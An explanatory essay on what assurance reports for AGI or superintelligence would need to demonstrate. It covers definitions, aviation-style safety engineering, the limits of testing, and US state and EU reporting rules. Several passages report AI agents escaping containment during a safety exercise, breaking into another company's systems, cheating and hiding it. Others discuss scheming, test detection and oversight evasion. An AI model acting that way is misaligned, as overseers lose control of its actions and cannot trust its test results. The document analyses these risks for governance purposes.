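# What a technical assurance report for AGI or artificial superintelligence would need to demonstrate

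## What is an assurance report, and what would AGI or superintelligence be?

A technical assurance report gives a regulator or an auditor justified confidence in stated claims about a system's safety. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. A superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), would far exceed the best people at most mental tasks. No law yet sets out what an assurance report for either kind of system would have to contain.

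On 3 September 2026, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, suggested that a model the company was releasing might count as AGI. The same day, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Anyone choosing between such positions needs to know what a developer would have to show, and to whom, to give other people good reason to believe that the system was safe enough.

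### Claims, evidence and someone to judge them

Assurance begins with a claim, which is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "This model will not attack computers outside its test environment." "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies, because it is hard to imagine what would count against it. The developer then offers evidence, such as test results, records of how it trained the model, or interviews with its staff. Someone who does not have to trust the developer judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

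OpenAI made a claim of this kind about GPT-6 Astra, the model it released that September. It had built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra did so in 0% of cases. The claim is specific, but a sceptical reader would still want to know how many cases there were. Zero breaches in 300 independent trials, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The reader would also ask whether Astra ran with its own safeguards on, and whether it recognised the test as a test. As Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, which makes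 a low count of breaches less reassuring.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that an outside assessor may do. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing went into training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the company that operates it. A verifier would check that the test behind OpenAI's 0% took place as described and produced that number. An evaluator would examine how Astra behaves more broadly, perhaps on tests that OpenAI did not design. An assurance report needs both, because even an accurately reported number may be the wrong one to rely on.

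The developer is poorly placed to make this judgment itself. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which the company decides when its own models are too risky to release while also trying to build more capable models quickly and win customers. They think publishing more information would not be enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

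Assurance reports also differ in how much confidence they provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower end, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues judge to be beyond present methods. At any level, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within weeks because developers constantly change their models, so the auditor should state the conditions under which it holds.

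Developers already publish a good deal about their models, but the usual documents serve a different purpose from an assurance report. A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how well it performs. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggested that cards for the most capable models should record how much their performance varies across tasks. A card from that year might have reported that a chatbot wrote short essays about as well as a typical skilled adult but did mathematics only a little better than an unskilled one. This information is useful, but the developer chooses what goes on the card, and no outsider has to agree with it.

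A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize reported two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are correct, but neither amounts to assurance until someone explains which claim it supports and whether the test setup resembles the one customers will use.

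A compliance checklist records whether a company has taken certain steps, such as writing a procedure for shutting down a model that misbehaves. The company can truthfully tick "yes" even if nobody has tested the procedure on a model that resists it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing itself could decay into this kind of "checkbox exercise". An assurance report may draw on a card, a score and a checklist, but its author must also argue from them to a conclusion about safety and submit that argument to someone who is free to reject it.

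### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind remarked that 100 experts would offer 100 related but different definitions of AGI. They treat AGI as a scale and grade a system by its performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. The examples below are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
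|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None in 2023 |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
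| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023; this cell is superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. It does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it does it, so their definition does not require consciousness or human-like understanding. It does not require deployment either, so a developer could have an AGI running inside the company that no customer had ever used.

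The scale has a large gap for a regulator, because Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or specify which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They hold that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could perform. It is fairly easy to show that a system is *not* an AGI at a given level, since failing a handful of ordinary tasks is enough, but to show that it is one, the system must pass most of a broad set of tasks, including new ones that testers keep adding. Safety claims about a general system face the same problem, because nobody can test everything the system might do without a complete list.

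Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scale itself. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they think it too crude to call a system either narrow or general, and propose five grades of generality instead. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts human psychological tests to measure this across ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. On that measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI's charter uses an economic test, under which an AGI must work autonomously and do better than people at most of the jobs that have economic value. Morris and colleagues thought this definition fitted their Virtuoso level best, two steps above the level they considered the closest match for many other definitions.

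A system could therefore qualify under one definition and fail under another even when everyone agrees on what it can do. This is the central complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that many of the definitions come from the companies building the models. Those companies have a stake in which definition is used. An assurance report would do better to state which tasks a system performs, at what level and with what tools, than to rely on the label.

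### Superintelligence

Superintelligence is also hard to define because no level of human performance marks where it begins. Morris and colleagues set the threshold at a general system outperforming every human across a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher threshold. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, whom an ASI would reliably outperform in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify under either definition, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

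The two thresholds are far apart. A system slightly better than the best individual in every field would be a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition, but Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI. A company's research staff, working together, might still be able to check that system's work. It is much less clear that they could check the work of a system that outperformed whole research fields. Some legislators have begun to write their own definitions of superintelligence, and the threshold they choose will determine which of these systems those definitions cover.

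### Where things stand in December 2026

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues described current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Three months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI might have arrived "about this time", perhaps with Astra. He personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

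In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

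AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It also separates Astra's abilities from those of OpenAI's other systems. An internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified the proof. An assurance report has to distinguish between models in this way, because results from one model may be weak evidence about another, and the most capable model may not be the one on sale.

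OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once had a formal procedure for declaring AGI, although its purpose was commercial. According to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), their contract from October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to confirm any such declaration. The panel's decision would have affected Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research and its share of revenue. In April 2026 the companies replaced this requirement with fixed dates. In September a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

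No public authority has replaced the panel, and no regulator has certified a system as AGI or adopted a definition that would let it do so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the US government's pre-release review of models is voluntary and explicitly does not count as clearance, and that Europe has no pre-release check.

### What the report would have to guard against

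A few terms cover the dangers that concern regulators most. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to attack a power grid. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Scheming is misalignment in which the system hides its aims from its developers so that it can pursue them later. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system.

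An incident from July 2026 illustrates misalignment. According to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The concealment resembles scheming, though the agents seem to have been trying only to complete their task. The incident was not a full loss of control, since OpenAI later disclosed the breach and built its 0% test around it.

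Morris and colleagues expected the mix of these dangers to change as systems move up their scale. They thought most risk below the Expert level would come from what people do with AI. The most serious risks, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, were most likely to emerge at the Virtuoso level and above. The risks would also depend heavily on how much autonomy people gave the system, which is a separate choice from how capable they make it.

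The most detailed plan Google DeepMind has published for handling such risks is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It covers systems up to the 99th percentile of skilled adults, the Virtuoso level on Morris and colleagues' scale, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Shah and colleagues do not think progress will halt there, and they see no fundamental obstacle to systems that surpass humans. They limit the plan because they assume that general capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so developers can test their methods on each generation and plan only for the next few. If that assumption failed, a report built on such a plan could quickly become out of date.

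Shah and colleagues also set aside mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it. They argue that standard safety engineering, especially testing, already works well when there is no adversary. Misuse and misalignment differ because a person or the AI system itself may be trying to defeat the safeguards.

A regulator who wanted an assurance report on an AGI or a superintelligence would have to decide what form the report should take, what evidence it should contain, and how it should differ from a report on a narrow system. Engineers build a narrow system for a bounded task, such as reading mammograms, in known conditions.

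## How are narrow systems shown to be safe, and how much of that carries over?

Engineers begin the safety work on a narrow system long before there is anything to test. They write down where the system will operate and what could go wrong there, and design it accordingly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the steps that industries such as aviation and nuclear power follow, and examines how far they apply to AI. Flight-control software is the classic example. The same steps apply to a medical device, such as a hypothetical AI program that reads mammograms.

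### From operating conditions to monitoring

Developers first specify the conditions in which the system will operate. For flight-control software, these include the type of aircraft, its range of speeds and altitudes, and its sensors. The developer of the mammogram reader might limit it to screening women aged 50 to 70, on three models of scanner, with a radiologist also checking every image. Engineers working on self-driving cars call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. A narrow domain leaves fewer situations to handle, but a person or another system then has to detect when the system has left it.

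Analysts next list the hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. In one established method, HAZOP, they consider what would happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or absent. A wrong output from the mammogram reader could be a missed tumour or a false alarm, and an absent one could be a scan that never reaches the radiologist. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts such as "is a lie" and "is biased". The analysis has to include people too, because a radiologist who has seen the software get 500 scans right may look less carefully at the next one.

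Each hazard then needs a tolerable failure rate. On a commercial aircraft, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type, which means a probability of roughly one in a billion per hour. The mammogram reader can have a much looser target, since a radiologist also reads the scan. Its developer could start from the error rate of radiologists working alone.

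Once the targets are set, engineers remove each hazard if they can and otherwise add a safeguard. For fire, they take away fuel and sources of ignition, or install a system to put the fire out. That system can also fail, so they add it to the hazard list and repeat the analysis. For the mammogram reader, a safeguard might be to reject any image from an unfamiliar scanner and send it to a radiologist. Engineers also keep the parts that matter for safety small and separate from the rest. They check that the finished system does what the design requires and that nothing else in it can cause harm.

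Testing comes next. Flight software runs in simulators and on test rigs before it flies, and the mammogram reader would work through old scans with known outcomes. A regulator or an approved body reviews the evidence and certifies a particular version. Monitoring continues as long as the system is in use. Airlines report incidents, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Hospitals could track the cancers that appear between screenings and check whether one scanner or age group accounts for a disproportionate share.

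### The documents the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to document much of this sequence. The category covers AI in certain sensitive uses and regulated products, including many medical devices. Under Article 11, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give the authorities the information they need to assess this.

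The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. The file opens with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and how it relates to earlier versions, and the other hardware and software the system can interact with. Later items cover how the provider developed and tested the system, the training data, human oversight, risk management and the plan for monitoring after sale. For the mammogram reader, an assessor could expect to find the approved scanner models, the source of the training images and the error rates for different groups of women. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that makers of products such as medical devices can combine this file with the one that product law already requires.

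The first item on the list would be the hardest for an AGI. An assessor can work out which hazards to look for from a description such as "detects suspected breast cancer in screening images", but not from "performs most cognitive tasks". Regulators also have little experience of judging these files. The EU has postponed the main obligations for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and other high-risk deadlines to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

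### Why testing alone is not enough

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no failures. A tester with such a record can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below this value. The same reasoning works for hours of operation if the failure rate stays constant.

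| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower figure of about 115,000 years for the one-in-a-billion target because they require less confidence. A system that has run for a billion hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another billion without failing, if the tester knows nothing else about it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

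Finding and fixing faults during testing does not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

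### How engineers get round this

Engineers make up the difference with evidence about the design. If they understand how a system works and have checked each part, they have reason to believe it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for some number of hours without failing, they can expect it to run for about ten times as long again. Engineers also don't need to prove the lifetime figure at the start. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, for which 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. That year's experience then supports the claim for the next. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

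All this depends on where the 95% comes from. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best development process can produce seriously flawed software, so a good process is not enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is 11 in 12. An aircraft needs far more confidence than that. The evidence has to concern the particular product, and someone has to be able to understand it.

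Simplicity makes such understanding possible. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing trusted designs in small steps and putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems. Similarly, Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proofs of correctness are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. In a nuclear power station, an elaborate control system runs the plant, while a much simpler system shuts it down if it crosses a safety limit. Most of the evidence that the plant is safe therefore has to be about the shutdown system. Engineers can guard some AI systems in the same way. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a marked block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and take over at the boundary, whatever the AI on board is doing.

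Redundant software is less dependable than it looks, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Suppose three such programs vote on each command, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that confirming this independence would take the same impossibly long tests that redundancy was meant to avoid. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, which can cause several programmers to make mistakes on the same ones. Redundancy works much better against hardware wear, because parts in separate boxes tend to fail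 independently.

Even in aviation, then, nobody has measured the software's failure rate at one in a billion before it flies. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical target for software errors, because no method of estimating them was reliable enough. They called the alternative, good practice and documentation, insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the way regulators certify them. Littlewood and Strigini later wrote, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the simulation's accuracy then mattered more. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to every kind of software. An AGI developer should not have to meet a standard of proof that aircraft makers have never met,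 but aircraft makers can draw on decades of operating experience and a detailed understanding of their designs.

### Which assumptions fail for AGI

An AGI can, by definition, do most cognitive tasks, so it has no natural limit equivalent to the drone's block of airspace. A developer can still confine a general model to one job. For example, the developer of a medical-advice service can block requests for instructions on making chemical weapons, because the service doesn't need to answer them. Such limits make the service easier to assure, but only while they hold. A capable system may find ways around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

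Without a bounded set of tasks, analysts cannot complete the hazard list. Aircraft engineers specify what each part should do before building it, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after training it (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Some hazards of true AGI are already familiar, so Bloomfield and Rushby probably go too far in considering it impossible to identify them in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) outlines a safety argument around two familiar hazards: a model that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers about its aims. Hazard lists for aircraft are never perfect either, but the gaps in an AGI's list could include abilities that nobody knows it has.

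Testing has a related problem, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials fairly sample how people will use the system. An aircraft maker can sample from known routes, weather and loads, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask an AGI to do. Rare failures make this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which one system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, testers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they found would barely lower the second system's failure rate. A general system that meets an endless variety of situations may well resemble the second.

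The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer reports 3,000 runs without a failure, but these are 100 slight variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the variations always succeed or fail together, the developer really has 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 0.1%. Running many copies of the model doesn't help, because they all have the same faults. After release, a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy at once, whereas other pilots don't all repeat one pilot's mistake at the same moment. Shared faults also weaken any plan to have one copy supervise another. If a model fails to detect a certain kind of attack one time in a thousand, a second copy could fail on the same cases, and the combined failure rate would still be one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million expected from two independent checkers.

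Flight software behaves on a test rig as it would in the air, provided it receives the same inputs. Some ordinary products are exceptions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. But engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find it. A highly capable model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. If it then behaved differently, the 3/*n* bound would apply only to its behaviour under test, however many more such trials were run.

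Regulators certify a particular version of flight software, and the manufacturer cannot change it at will. AI developers update their models often, and Lee and colleagues note that a company using another firm's model may have no control over when it changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it has not except to run the software for a long time without failure. The software around a model matters too, since the same GPT-6 Astra model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on that software. If an AGI kept learning while in use, or helped to train its successor, there might never be a fixed version to certify.

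The value of design evidence depends on how well examiners understand the design. In classical assurance, engineers can explain why each critical part does what it does. Developers of machine learning systems set billions of numerical values through training, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that nobody understands the result well enough to assure it directly. The difficulty would grow with a superintelligence, because examiners might be unable to judge either its work or its inner workings. Some answers, however, are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a small, well-understood program can verify a formal mathematical proof without any knowledge of how the AI found it. But many decisions that people might hand to an AGI, such as how to run a company or respond to a military threat, have no proof to check.

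Classical assurance also assumes that people will survive a failure and learn from it. Designers of commercial aircraft must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault usually appears in a minor incident first. Building confidence year by year relies on these warnings and on being able to ground the fleet. If an AGI copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, or helped someone release a dangerous virus, the developer could not undo the harm by withdrawing the product. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers cannot rely on recovering from failure when a system's failure would be irreversible, but they would still use the same monitoring methods to detect near misses early enough to act.

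Some of these assumptions are easier to restore than others. A developer can freeze a version of the system, restrict its access to tools and vary the tests. These steps help most with a system near the lower end of the AGI range that is used for a few well-defined jobs. They help much less with a system that can recognise tests, do work its examiners cannot judge, or cause irreversible harm.

### What carries over

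Hazard analysis is useful even when it misses some hazards, particularly if it covers the people and institutions around the system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which one such method found previously unrecognised hazards in two AI systems, one for monitoring drug prescriptions and one for recognising faces in the criminal justice system. For an AGI, the analysis would have to start before training. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety arguments for the most advanced models because it concentrates on the moment of release, when the developer argues that the system is safe because testers have found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. An AI developer might similarly remove dangerous material from the training data or choose a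 design whose reasoning is easier to follow.

Configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of what the certified system consists of, also carries over and may matter more for AI. A certificate that named only "GPT-6 Astra" would be too vague, as the ARC-AGI-3 result shows. The record would have to specify the model version, its instructions, the tools and memory available to it, and the safeguards in force. If any of these change, the developer should check which earlier test results still apply.

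AI regulators could adopt aviation's approach to incidents with few changes. Airlines report minor failures as well as crashes, and investigators look for causes before assigning blame. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults this way substantially improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect. They also recommend tracking small violations that warn of larger ones. For example, a self-driving car that often passes within a metre of pedestrians has a problem even if it has never hit anyone. An AI developer could count how often its agents try to exceed their permissions, including attempts that its safeguards block.

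Simple guards can also carry over if developers place them outside the model. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above a fixed limit, whatever arguments an AI offers. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer such external checks to safeguards built into the model, which are likely to miss the same dangers the model does. But they do not think guards could contain an AGI in general, because a guard must interpret a situation well enough to detect that an action is dangerous.

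Independent review is the easiest practice to transfer, though doing it properly would be expensive. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with having a "red team" of testers probe a model for help with weapons of mass destruction, which they consider a reasonable start but far too little for a danger of that size. Even in aviation, not all reviewers are independent. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's own engineers approve work on its behalf, because they know the product best. The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Regulators have since strengthened it, and Bloomfield and Rushby think it has otherwise worked well. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the developer's staff, and would probably have fewer experts of its own to check what they approved.

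## What must developers report now, and what would pending law add?

Developers of the most capable general models already have to report on severe risks in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. None of these rules depends on whether a model counts as AGI. The states regulate "frontier models", which they define by the computing power used in training, and place most duties on developers with large revenues.

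The rules differ in what the developer has to show. Suppose testers try to get a new model to help them make a biological weapon, and the developer has decided to release the model only if fewer than 5% of attempts succeed. California makes the developer publish its approach to setting such limits and summarise the results. Illinois will also make it hire an auditor to check whether it followed its own rules. Neither state requires anyone to decide whether 5% is low enough. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer has to defend its decision to the regulator. A bill in the US Congress would have a licensed outsider judge that decision.

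### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessment, protection of unreleased models against theft, the response to incidents, and the risks of internal use, including a model evading the company's oversight. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

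Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report includes basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. A model card that contains all this meets the requirement. The legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but found their reporting inconsistent and sometimes insufficient.

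SB 53 covers models that no customer has used, which matters if a developer first runs an AGI in-house. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

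New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It requires the same kind of framework, described "in detail", and the same kind of transparency report, but shortens the deadline for ordinary incident reports to 72 hours. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and developers need its agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

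### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois copies most of this and adds an annual independent audit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, lists what the auditor's report must contain:

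- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reporting;
- any material departures, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework;
- the people who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
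- the methods and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials are entitled to the redacted copy.

An auditor of the hypothetical bioweapons test would check that the developer ran it, recorded the results accurately and did not release a model that exceeded the limit. An auditor who thought the limit should be 0.1% could presumably say so in the report, but the required recommendations concern compliance, and the developer would still pass. The developer could even raise the limit to 10%, because all three states let it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within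 30 days.

This makes the state laws weaker than they appear, because a developer that writes a vague framework has fewer commitments it could break. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance, and questions whether laws centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. All three states do, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Published claims are more useful to a regulator than private ones because outsiders can compare them with later events, and a regulator must know a developer's limits before anyone can argue that they are too loose.

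### The European Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, those large enough to affect society as a whole). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and providers can demonstrate compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission.

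A signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This report is closer to an assurance report than any other document developers must now produce. In it, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and identify the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

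In the bioweapons example, the developer would have to publish the 5% limit and explain why a model that helps in up to 5% of attempts is safe to release, perhaps because its help is too incomplete to be useful. If testers succeeded in 1% of attempts, the developer could describe the gap as a margin for skilled attackers whom its testers failed to imitate. It might acknowledge that the argument would fail if someone published a reliable way round the safeguards, or if the developer gave the model access to laboratory equipment. An assessor can dispute each of these statements, and the AI Office can use the last one to decide what to watch for after release.

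The acceptability judgment also applies before release. According to a summary of the code in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories undertake to decide whether to go ahead with a model's development, release and use based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based on the code, with sections on how to determine that a risk is acceptable and when future models are likely to reach higher risk tiers.

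But the developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and writes the report itself, so it could produce a well-organised justification for a bad decision. The Model Report protects people only if officials can recognise a weak argument and are willing to act on it.

EU regulators have had the legal power to act since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), they can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the largest fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall.

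Before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission called technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". It planned to continue or intensify them and to use formal powers where discussion was not sufficient. These discussions may fix many problems faster than a legal case could, but they give outsiders little evidence for judging the regulator. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The postponement of the EU's rules for high-risk systems does not directly affect the Commission's enforcement powers.

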